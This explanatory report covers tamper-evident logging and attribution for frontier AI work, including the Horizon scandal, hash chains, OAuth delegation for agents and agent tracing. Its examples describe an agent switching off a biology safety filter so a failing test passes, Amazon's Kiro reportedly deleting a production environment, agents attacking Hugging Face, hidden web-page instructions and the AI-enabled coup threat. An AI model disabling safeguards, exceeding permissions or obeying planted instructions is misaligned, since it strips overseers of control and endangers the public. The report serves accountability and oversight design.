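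The techniques that Open Security Architecture lists, again from NIST's text, include digital signatures and digital message receipts. Osei's hardware key holds a secret number that never leaves it. When he makes a request, the tool sends the details to the key, he touches the key, and the key computes a signature from the details and the secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number, but nobody can produce one without the key. If someone later changes the filter's name in the entry, the signature no longer matches the entry. A password can't provide this evidence, because typing it correctly produces nothing that matches only one request.

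"Irrefutable" is too strong, since Osei may have lent his key or approved a request that malicious software had altered. But signatures also protect him, because an administrator who controls the log but not his key cannot forge his signature on an entry. If the log also returns a signed receipt for each entry, Osei can show that he reported switching the filter back on, even if that entry later disappears.

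### The Post Office Horizon case

The subpostmasters who ran post office branches in the UK under contract lacked this kind of protection. They kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office introduced from about September 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable and often prosecuted. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), the courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist.

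About 555 claimants sued. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), answered 15 questions that the two sides had agreed on. Most concerned software faults, which he found had caused false shortfalls many times. Four concerned what Fujitsu's own staff could do to a branch's accounts and what records they left.

Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transaction data, install fixes that affected it, and rebuild it, all without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Post Office staff could only insert transactions, and only from inside the branch. A Fujitsu witness, Torstein Godeseth, confirmed in court that a transaction Fujitsu had inserted would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

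Two years earlier, Jenkins (2017) had given a more reassuring account in *Database Security in Horizon Online*, a confidential Fujitsu note. In the older version of Horizon, Jenkins wrote, a message inserted at a central server would carry that server's number, not a till's, and would stand out in any extract. Jenkins also mentioned that someone might insert messages into a till's own store, but did not say that those would stand out. By the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses had accepted the account of Richard Roll, a former employee who had described the insertions.

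The most powerful kind of access was a role called APPSUP. Both sides' experts agreed that anyone who had it could do more or less what they wanted. Fujitsu's whole support team had the role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to. The logs of what such users did were poor throughout:

| Period | What the privileged-access logs contained |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing, because there were no such logs |
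| 2009 to July 2015 | When a user logged on and off, but not what the user did |
| After July 2015 | More detail, but the experts agreed that it was not useful evidence of remote access |

Jenkins wrote in his note that, after July 2015, the log recorded every action, including the exact database command. The experts took a different view, which the court accepted, though Jenkins and the experts may have been describing different parts of the system. Fujitsu also kept written records of changes to data, but Fraser found that these were piecemeal. He found that staff wrote a fair proportion of them after the event, and that in many cases the person who raised the record was also meant to monitor the change. The auditors Ernst & Young had recorded the weak controls in 2011, and Fujitsu did not correct them promptly.

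How often staff used the access is uncertain. The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019, which the Post Office's expert equated to about one person using it each working day. Fraser accepted a rate of roughly once a day over the whole life of the system, as far as records existed. There were no logs to count before 2009, so the estimate for those years depends on staff having behaved as they did later. It also includes every use of the role, whether or not anyone altered an account. Between 2009 and 2015, an engineer would have left the same two log entries whether they logged on to read a table or to delete a transaction.

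Fraser found that privileged access had sometimes affected branch accounts, but he made no finding about the cause of any particular claimant's loss. Without adequate logs, neither a subpostmaster accused of theft nor Fujitsu could show whether someone at Fujitsu had changed the figures.

#### What the inquiry has added

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first of six volumes in July 2025, on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. It found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Fraser had accepted that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was relatively robust, but the inquiry warned that newer evidence may undermine this.

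The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published the volumes covering who did what. Its chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the five remaining volumes would appear together and were still some months away. In mid-November its website still offered only the first volume. The police are also investigating, and Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in May 2026 that they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

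### Chaining the entries together

Horizon protected some of its records against later alteration. Some time after one o'clock each morning, the newer version copied the previous day's messages from the tills into files and computed a cryptographic seal for each file, which any later change to the file would break. Before the files were sealed, a privileged user could in theory replace the messages. Jenkins explained that the user would write false messages to match the real ones one for one, so that the numbering had no gaps, and then create a new signing key for the till. To make that key look genuine, the user would read the central system's private key from another database and sign the new key with it, and the overnight process would then seal the false messages.

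Jenkins thought that this would be very difficult and that the logs would almost certainly expose it. But one of those logs was a table of privileged users' actions that the same users could manipulate until it was copied each night, and nobody examined it regularly. Removing old entries would leave a trace, but not the full details.

A hash chain can shorten the unprotected period from a day to minutes. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that fits a given hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with invented hashes far shorter than real ones:

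| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:58, Brandt approves one hour | start | 7c1a |
| 2 | 18:04, Osei switches the filter off | 7c1a | e940 |
| 3 | 18:09, Hall opens the filter's settings | e940 | 25bf |

Suppose that Osei administers the log and wants to replace his name in entry 2 with Brandt's:

1. He changes the name. The contents no longer give the hash e940, so anyone who recalculates it will notice.
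2. He replaces e940 with the correct hash for the new contents, say 81d3. Entry 3 still contains e940 as its previous hash, so the chain breaks there.
3. He recalculates entry 3 and every entry after it. A computer can do this in seconds for a log of modest size, and the rewritten chain passes every check.

The chain alone therefore protects the log only against someone who cannot rewrite all of it. To expose a rewrite by Osei, the system has to send the latest hash at intervals to a place he can't reach. If it deposited 25bf at 18:10, his rewritten chain will have a different hash at entry 3, and an auditor who compares the two will know that someone changed the log. Depositing a 32-byte hash every ten minutes adds up to 144 hashes a day, or less than 5 kilobytes. Osei can still rewrite any entries made since the last deposit, so the system should make an extra deposit immediately after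 the most serious actions.

A mismatch does not show what the original entry contained or who altered it. The investigator needs a separate copy of the log to find that out.

### Proving a single entry

An auditor who wants to check one entry in a chain needs every entry from that one to the next deposited hash, including many unrelated to the case. A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs. With four entries, the system hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together, hashes C and D together, and then hashes the two results together to get the root, which it deposits outside.

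To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, the hash D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor calculates C from the entry, combines it with D, combines the result with the hash of A and B, and checks that the answer matches the deposited root. This proof takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds another pairing and so another hash. A log of 1,048,576 entries is 20 doublings of a single entry, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

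The company could thus show a regulator the entry for Osei's filter without revealing the other 1,048,575 entries. The proof confirms only that this entry is in the log. If Brandt had withdrawn her approval at 18:01, the company could prove her approval without disclosing the withdrawal. To rule that out, the regulator would need every entry about the filter for that evening, and some assurance that there were no others.

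Both structures also preserve false entries. If Horizon had chained its records, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted under a subpostmaster's identity would still have appeared as the subpostmaster's. Neither structure can reveal an action that nobody logged. Numbering the entries helps a little. Each auditable message from a Horizon till had its own number, so a missing message left a gap, but a change that bypassed the tills would never have received a number. An AI developer can look for such changes by comparing the log with the live system. If the filter is off and the last entry records it as on, someone has changed it by a route that isn't logged.

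### A prototype for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies hash chains to the development and use of AI models. It addresses cases where an organisation's tools record which version of a model was live, but the approval for that version is in somebody's email. Its log puts both in one sequence.

The design has three layers. In the first, small programs attached to existing tools report events such as the start of a training run or a change to a live model's settings. People use a separate tool to record approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements, for instance that the company has a licence for some data. The second layer stores the events in a chain, and the third lets an auditor check the chain and find every event involving one model. Each event has a time, an actor, a type, identifiers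 for the model, data and deployment, and a field for details.

Ojewale and colleagues built a working version as a free Python software library, which reports the position of the first entry that fails the check. They published a short sample log and worked through two invented cases, one about a program that drafts doctors' notes and the other about a bank's chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could see from the log which version and instructions were in use that day and who had approved them, but it would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice.

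This demonstration shows that the software can be built, but it did not test whether the software helps. No investigator tried the log on a real incident, and the researchers call the extra work modest but did not measure it. They also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short. That is true only with an outside deposit, because deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Their wider design does include outside timestamping and signatures as options.

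A single "actor" field does not separate the person from the account, session and device, so a developer would have to add more fields for privileged actions. The design allows extra required fields. Users of the approval tool also type in the name of the person responsible for the decision, so Osei could enter Brandt's name unless the company connects the tool to individual logins.

### Who should hold the log

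A company can stop Osei from editing the record of his own actions by giving another team control of the log. Someone outside that team then needs to hold the record of its members' actions. This separation doesn't work for the head of the company, because every team reports to her. If she orders the log's administrators not to log her account because her work concerns a confidential merger, they may not feel able to refuse.

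Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could replace many of these people. Davidson and colleagues worry that a few executives or officials could become the only people able to use such systems, which they call "exclusive access". The term means that a small group controls a capability, not that operators take turns.

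They think it could happen gradually. As models become more dangerous, companies restrict them to fewer employees, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it would make her more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could cite national security. Meanwhile, AI would take over the research that now requires many employees to work with the newest model, so fewer people would be able to notice.

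Their remedies include security that holds against the most senior insiders. For models without safeguards, they suggest allowing access only through a channel that records and monitors use, or only with several people's permission. They would also save a hash of each newly trained model in several safe places, so that people could later check the weights for tampering. Companies would tell trusted outsiders who was using AI in high-stakes settings, for what, and with how much computing power.

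Davidson and colleagues' argument supports having outsiders hold the logs, though they do not propose it. Information about an executive's use of AI is a weak check if the executive can edit it first. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, and they put more hope in those that no one person can remove. A legal duty to deposit hashes outside the company would be one of these. The chief executive could order her staff to stop making the deposits, but the custodian would notice within minutes and could ask why.

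The danger they describe was hypothetical when they wrote in April 2025, because it depends on AI well beyond the systems of that time. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. Outside custody of the log is also useful when nobody is attempting a coup. After the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, the public had only a senior colleague's word that Elon Musk was not involved, which may well have been true. If the log had been deposited outside the company, a third party could have checked that the record of the edit had not changed since.

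The custodian also has to be independent of the people whose actions the log records. Fujitsu held Horizon's audit records outside the Post Office, but its own staff had made the changes in question. The Post Office had to request the records from Fujitsu, which charged for them. Subpostmasters, who had the most to lose, could see their branch's transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60.

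An outside custodian could hold more or less of the log:

| What the custodian holds | What it makes possible | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | Detecting later changes to the log | Almost nothing |
| An encrypted copy, with the key held by someone else | Recovering entries that the company deleted or altered | Nothing readable until the two cooperate |
| A readable copy | Noticing misuse while it is going on | Staff names, security arrangements and research secrets |

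Hashes are small and harmless to share, so a developer could deposit them with several custodians, such as an auditor, a regulator and a university. Using several also helps because Davidson and colleagues count governments among the possible culprits. A head of state who controlled the regulator would still have to persuade the other two to cooperate. An encrypted copy is worth the extra trouble for the few actions that could do lasting harm, such as copying weights. A readable copy of everything would be harder to justify, because it would give whoever held it a detailed guide to the company's defences.

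### Secrecy, privacy and retention

The log is sensitive because its useful details include each engineer's working hours and mistakes, and which safeguards were off at a given moment. This information would be valuable to a hostile manager or a thief. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, preferring facts about an event to its full text, and recording who reads the log. They also warn against using a log as an excuse to watch workers.

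These aims partly conflict with attribution, since an investigator needs to know the person and device. A company can reduce the conflict by logging privileged actions in full but not every keystroke, and by requiring a stated reason before anyone looks up a colleague's history. An outside copy could use employee numbers instead of names, but the company would then have to deposit a hash of the list that links numbers to people. Otherwise, somebody could quietly reassign a number after an incident.

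Such a log takes up too little storage to justify deleting it early. At 160 privileged changes a day and two kilobytes each, ten years of entries would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. A log of every conversation with a public model would be much larger, and Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use and monitoring to produce millions of records.

Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, but harm can take years to surface. Fujitsu deleted Horizon's audit records after seven years. According to Jenkins, it stopped doing so in about 2014, by which time the records from before 2007 were gone, but the court case covered events from 2000 onwards.

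Deleting an entry normally breaks a hash chain, so the system can keep personal details in a separate file and put only their hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the details and the chain still passes its checks. The system needs to hash each name together with a random number, because otherwise anyone with a staff list could hash the names in turn until one matched. If an administrator deletes the details too soon, the remaining hash shows that something is missing.

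Davidson and colleagues note that logs can create legal risk because a court may demand them as evidence, which gives companies another, less respectable reason to delete them. A developer should therefore set the retention period before anything goes wrong and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports an incident. Nobody whose actions are under investigation should be able to lift the suspension.

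## Recording the person behind an AI agent's actions

A protected log preserves whatever the system wrote in it, even if the entry doesn't mention that an AI agent took the action. Suppose Osei opens a session with his hardware key at 17:38, sets an agent to repair a failing safety test, and goes to dinner. At 18:04 the agent switches off the filter on dangerous biology questions, because the test passes without it. The log entry has Osei's name, account, session and laptop, and it would be identical if he had switched the filter off himself.

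Osei is the operator either way, since he set the agent to work. But an investigator who doesn't know about the agent will ask him why he switched the filter off, though he may not know it is off. He could also blame the agent for something he did by hand, and nothing in the log would disprove it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's requests without distinguishing them from the user's own, and calls the result a "black hole for accountability".

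### Impersonation and delegation

In impersonation, an agent acts through a person's own account, so the record shows only the person. In delegation, it acts for the person under its own identity, so the record shows both. The log entry for 18:04 would differ as follows:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Osei | Osei |
| Acting account | "osei" | "repair-agent", for "osei" |
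| Task | No entry | 884, "Repair the failing safety test", set by Osei at 17:40 UTC |
| Time | 18:04:27 UTC | 18:04:27 UTC |
| Action | Switch off the biology filter | Switch off the biology filter |
| Permission used | Any that Osei has | Change safety filters, until 20:00 UTC |

With the delegation entry, an investigator can read the agent's instructions and history before questioning Osei about his motives. A separate identity also lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than Osei has. If the agent had been allowed to edit tests but not filters, it could not have turned the filter off.

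Delegation is hardest to arrange for agents that click through a browser as a person would, in a session where the user is already logged in. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. A company can at least give the agent a separate browser and its own login.

Requiring someone to touch the hardware key before each privileged action would also distinguish Osei's actions from the agent's, because software cannot touch a key, but Osei is at dinner and can't touch it either. South describes a standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that lets an agent send a request to Osei's phone and carry on with other work until he answers. The log then shows his approval as well as the agent's action. The company should limit such requests to privileged actions, because an agent can make hundreds of changes in seconds, far more than Osei could review.

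### How a token carries two names

Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let a program act for a person without learning the person's password. The program presents a token, a short digital message that the receiving service can check. The statements inside a token are called claims. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to get a token that names both a person and an agent:

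1. Osei logs in and gets a token whose "sub" claim, short for subject, is "osei".
2. The agent gets a token in its own name, "repair-agent".
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It labels Osei's as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and asks for access to the filter console.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Osei. His token can include a "may_act" claim that names the agent.
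5. The server issues a new token. Its "sub" is still "osei", and an extra claim, "act", short for actor, contains "repair-agent".
6. The agent presents the new token to the filter console, which copies both names into its log.

A company that uses token exchange may still end up with impersonation, because the standard allows the server to leave out "act". The new token then looks like one that Osei obtained himself. Even when the token identifies the agent, the console's programmers may have copied only "sub" into the log, in which case an investigator will see only "osei".

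### From a person to a tool

Agents often pass parts of their work to other agents. Suppose the repair agent starts a second agent to run the tests, and that agent uses a filter tool to send the command to the server where the filter runs. At each exchange, the new actor goes on the outside of the "act" claim and the earlier ones move inward:

| Who sends the request | "sub" | "act", newest first |
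|---|---|---|
| Osei | osei | None |
| Repair agent | osei | repair-agent |
| Test agent | osei | test-agent, repair-agent |
| Filter tool | osei | filter-tool, test-agent, repair-agent |

The last row is the easiest to lose. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. According to South, the protocol had not fully standardised how a tool should identify itself to the next service, so developers wrote their own solutions. If the filter tool uses its own key, the server's log will contain only "filter-tool", and an investigator will have to match the time of the entry against the tool's log to trace the action to Osei.

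Even a complete list of names is limited evidence of who was behind an action. Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only. The receiving service uses the token's main claims and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request, and the standard does not specify how to check that the history survived several exchanges intact. An agent that exchanges the same token twice, for instance to narrow its permissions, can also appear twice in the list. South argues that the last service in the chain should be able to verify the whole path back to the person cryptographically. In April 2026, McGuinness (2026) still found no consistent way to represent such chains across the existing standards. McGuinness's document, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, was an individual proposal due to expire on 1 November.

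Handovers can also leave the wrong name in the log. If Osei passes the repair agent to Brandt at 19:00, tokens issued earlier still contain "osei", and so will any log entries made with them. The company has to withdraw the old tokens and issue new ones in Brandt's name. This is fairly simple if agents must request each token from a central server and the tokens expire quickly. Some newer kinds of token let an agent make a copy with fewer permissions for another agent without contacting any server. This saves time, but South describes withdrawing permission from every agent along a chain of such copies as a largely unsolved problem. Limiting how many times each token can be used partly helps.

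Most of these difficulties are worse between companies than within one. South considers existing standards adequate for agents that use one organisation's systems while the user waits. A frontier developer controls its own servers, so it can require an "act" claim for every privileged action there. Agents that run overnight are harder to handle because they may still be running when their tokens expire.

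### The AWS outage of December 2025

A dispute at Amazon involves an AI agent that worked with an engineer's permissions. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a customer-facing system at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had failed for 13 hours in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment in which the system ran.

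The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. It described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. In both cases, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

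Amazon replied the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Only one service had failed, in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they are spending. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it argued that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) could cause the same problem with any tool or with a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts.

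Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, it had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if that incident affected only something internal.

Neither account of the December incident disputes that an engineer had too much access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon later introduced safeguards including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. Peer review could catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the new rule is consistent with either explanation, although The Decoder finds the safeguards hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error.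 Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who the "user" in "user error" was. The phrase suggests the engineer who was working with Kiro, but somebody else may have misconfigured the role. Different records would lead to different people:

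| What a record might show | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|
| The deletion used an engineer's role | The engineer |
| The role allowed more than AWS intended | Whoever set up the role or last changed it |
| Kiro asked before deleting, and someone agreed | The person who agreed |
| Kiro's settings let it delete without asking | Whoever chose those settings |
| The usual second approval did not apply | Whoever made the exception |

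If Kiro had the engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported, an ordinary access log would be enough for the first row. The other rows need a history of changes to roles, settings and approval rules. The engineer is therefore the easiest person to name, even if someone else could better have prevented the outage. Neither account describes Amazon's logs, so the company may have had all of these records. If AWS had instead given Kiro its own identity, someone would have had to add that permission to Kiro's own list before Kiro could delete a production environment.

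### How much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log connects actions to people. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the action and stopping at the first missing link.

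Suppose the repair agent's work leads to four actions:

| Action | True chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test results | Tool, repair agent, Osei | 3 of 3 |
| Switch off the filter | Tool, test agent, repair agent, Osei | 2 of 4 |
| Restart the test | Tool, test agent, repair agent, Osei | 4 of 4 |
| Send a report | Tool, test agent, repair agent, Osei | 3 of 4 |

The auditor recovers two of the four chains in full, so completeness is 50%. Depth is 12 links divided by four actions, or 3. That is close to the true average of 3.75, but Osei is missing from half the actions because the person is always the last link. Completeness is therefore the more useful measure for a company that wants to identify people, while depth is more useful to an engineer looking for where the chain breaks. A log that named Osei but neither the tool nor the agents would score zero on both measures,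 even though it contains the operator's name.

Nian and colleagues report no value of either measure for any real system, but they do report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its signed records reliably identified whatever made the call, but only part of the chain above it. Nian and colleagues list recording the whole chain across several agents as an open problem.

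They also tried to recover the chain when the logs are gone, by hiding statistical signals in the text that agents write. In groups of four to six agents, this method matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When they removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%. Even a perfect result would identify only the agent, so an investigator would still need a record of who had set it to work. The researchers built all of these tools themselves, examined only open-source projects and have not yet fully audited any one system.

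### When one agent has several tasks

Suppose Osei and Brandt share an agent. Osei asks it to summarise test failures, and Brandt asks it to tidy up an old set of permissions. Over the next six minutes, the agent reads four files, changes a permission and posts a message. The log correctly records the agent for each action, but if it has no field for the task, it doesn't show which request led to the permission change.

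*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that no analysis of a log without a task field can determine in general which task each entry belongs to. Two different assignments of entries to tasks can produce the same log, so the log cannot show which assignment is right. Better analysis software will not solve this problem. An investigator can still make a good guess here, because Brandt's request was about permissions and Osei's was not.

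Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to see how far guesses go wrong. One method grouped actions by trace, an identifier that links a request to the requests it causes. When a task read from several tools in parallel, this method typically found only 6% of the task's actions, because they were split across a median of 35 unconnected groups. When agents retried failed steps, it found 4%. A stronger method combined traces with timing, user, agent and tool. It typically found every action in the task but left more than 1,000 possible ways to divide the actions among tasks. When agents started other agents, it left more than 100,000.

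Their remedy is a gateway between the agents and their tools, which gives each task an ID, links that ID to a person who has logged in, and attaches it to every action. If the agent starts another agent, the new task gets its own ID, linked to the original task's ID. The gateway creates the IDs itself, because an agent that could write its own might put Brandt's task ID on Osei's work. If an action arrives without an ID, the entry records the task as unknown, so an investigator can tell a gap in the records from an action that belonged to no task.

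In a small trial, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. At a million agent actions a day, that would be 247 megabytes, a small amount to store. The simulation shows how badly the alternatives do on workloads designed to be difficult. It does not test the remedy, since an action with a task ID belongs to a known task by definition. An action that bypasses the gateway leaves no log entry.

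The ID also doesn't prove that Osei asked for an action. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, the log will still record the resulting actions under his task. Mishra and Sharad accept this because they aim to record which authority the agent used, not what Osei intended.

### Tracing an agent from outside

An organisation attacked by somebody else's agent has none of these records. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face could see what they were doing on its servers, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it became clear whose agents they were only when the two investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

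Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace such agents when they use a model on an AI company's servers. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a support message. It then asks AI companies to search their logs from a narrow period for that signal. A match leads to a session and the account billed for it.

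In the researchers' tests, an exact code was enough when the agent's owner was not trying to hide. They recovered every code they had planted in conversations. On web pages, some agents shorten the text before the model reads it, so the code has to be somewhere that survives. For owners who rewrite incoming text to avoid detection, the researchers used combinations of five features, such as a topic or a tone of voice, and counted a match if three or four were present. Without any attempt at evasion, the results were:

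| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Evasion lowered the detection rates, especially in conversations and when the owner knew which features to look for. It also tended to make the agent perform its task less well. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

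Even a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches if 10,000 conversations are going on during the search period and only one is the right one. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a ranked list for investigators to review. The list alone would be far too weak to justify closing someone's account.

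The search also identifies only an account. In the Hugging Face case, it would presumably have led to an account that OpenAI used for its own evaluation, and only OpenAI's internal records could have identified the person who started the evaluation. If a thief ran a stolen copy of the weights on private computers, no company would have a log to search.

### Which person to name

Even a complete record may contain several people for one action, so a company needs a rule for choosing among them. It could name whoever started the task, whoever last approved it, or a standing owner who is responsible for the agent at all times. The choice is easy when Osei starts an agent, approves its work and owns it. It is harder in cases like these:

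| How the agent started | Whoever started the task | Whoever last approved | Standing owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule, at 02:00 | Osei, who created the schedule in March, though Brandt changed it in June | Whoever approved the June change, since nobody approved tonight's run | Hall |
| Another agent started it | Osei, if every link in the chain survived | Whoever approved the second agent's permissions, perhaps for a different job | Hall, or someone in another team if the two agents have different owners |
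| Someone who left in August had set it up | The former employee, who can no longer stop it | Possibly another former employee | Hall, if someone transferred the agent in time |

Naming the person who started the task comes closest to identifying the operator, but scheduled tasks need an adjustment. If Osei scheduled the agent to run on a test server and Brandt switched it to the public model in June, the log should name Brandt for tonight's action. To make this possible, the log can record who last changed the agent's instructions, permissions or schedule, and what they changed.

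The last approver is a good person to name if they approved the particular action. An approval in June for a nightly job is weak evidence that the person approved what the agent chose to do in November. People also approve work they have not checked. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If the company required no approval, as the Financial Times reported of AWS, there is no approver to name.

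A standing owner is the only one of the three the company can be sure of finding at 02:00, because it can refuse to run an agent that has no current owner. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM, a standard for creating and removing staff accounts, that would give each agent an entry with its own owners. The paper also advises against tying an agent too closely to one user's work, and calls for a formal process to transfer an agent or delete its identity when it is no longer needed. When an owner's account closes, the system could let the current run finish under a colleague's supervision and refuse to start the next one. But if Hall owns 300 agents, the company can learn from her name whom to phone, but little about who caused the action.

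A log should therefore keep all three names in separate fields. A single field for the "responsible person" would force someone to choose one name before anyone knows what went wrong. To attribute an action, an investigator would begin with whoever started the task or last changed it. The owner's name would matter most when somebody has to stop a running agent.

Agents that take instructions from a whole team are the hardest case. South notes that OAuth was designed around individual users and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. Suppose Brandt writes in a team chat, "Loosen the biology filter on the test server", and Osei adds, "Do the public model too." The agent does both. If the log lists only Brandt, because she started the conversation, Osei's request will appear under her name. The gateway could avoid this by treating each message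 as a separate task, checking its sender's permissions and recording which message led to which action. If Osei was allowed to request the change to the public model, the log would then list it under his name.

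## Deciding whether the named person should answer

When a log lists a harmful action under Osei's name, the company has good reason to question him but not yet to blame him. It first has to decide whether he took the action, either himself or through an agent. If he did, it then has to decide whether he knew enough and had enough control to deserve blame. This order keeps investigators from using suspicion about his motives to make up for weak evidence about who acted. An investigator who hears that Osei was angry about his bonus may start to treat a doubtful login as certainly his, although 20 of his colleagues may have been just as angry.

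### Whether it was this person

Suppose that at 22:10 on a Tuesday, a session under Osei's name copied a file of model weights to an outside server. Osei says that he did nothing of the kind. At least four other explanations would leave much the same entry:

| What may have happened | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole or borrowed his login | The session came from a laptop he has never used | A camera shows him at his own laptop at 22:10 |
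| He left his screen unlocked | The session had been idle for 40 minutes before the command | Someone touched his hardware key seconds before the copy, and he had the key with him |
| An agent departed from its task | The command came from a program the agent had started, and its instructions don't mention weights | No agent was running under his account |
| The log is wrong | The network's own records show no transfer that evening | The network recorded a transfer of the same size at the same time |

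If an agent copied the file, Osei is still the operator, and the investigator next has to find out what he told it to do. Under any of the other three explanations, he may have had nothing to do with the copying. Most of the evidence in the table comes from outside the disputed log, and the company has to collect it quickly because cameras, for example, often overwrite their footage within weeks.

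#### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example can show how much corroborating evidence helps. Suppose the account holder was responsible for 700 of 1,000 harmful sessions, and that the hardware key, laptop and office badge all point to the account holder in 95% of those 700 sessions and in 5% of the other 300.

| Sessions | Holder acted | Someone or something else acted | Probability that the holder acted |
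|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Corroborated | 665 | 15 | 98% |
| Corroborated, if a helper can supply it in half of the other cases | 665 | 150 | 82% |

The helper makes no difference to the 665 sessions in which the holder acted. The probability falls because the same evidence now appears ten times as often when the holder is innocent. An investigator should therefore ask both how well the evidence fits Osei and how easily someone else could have produced it.

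Missing corroboration is also evidence. On the original figures, 320 sessions have no corroboration, and the holder acted in only 35 of them, or 11%. A company that looks for Osei's badge record, doesn't find it and leaves its assessment unchanged is ignoring evidence in his favour.

If Osei keeps his key, laptop and badge in one bag, they are worth little more than one piece of evidence, because whoever took the bag would have all three. The evidence from each item is 19 times likelier if he acted (95% divided by 5%). Multiplying the prior odds by 19 once puts the odds that he acted near 44 to 1, while doing so for each item would wrongly put them at about 16,000 to 1.

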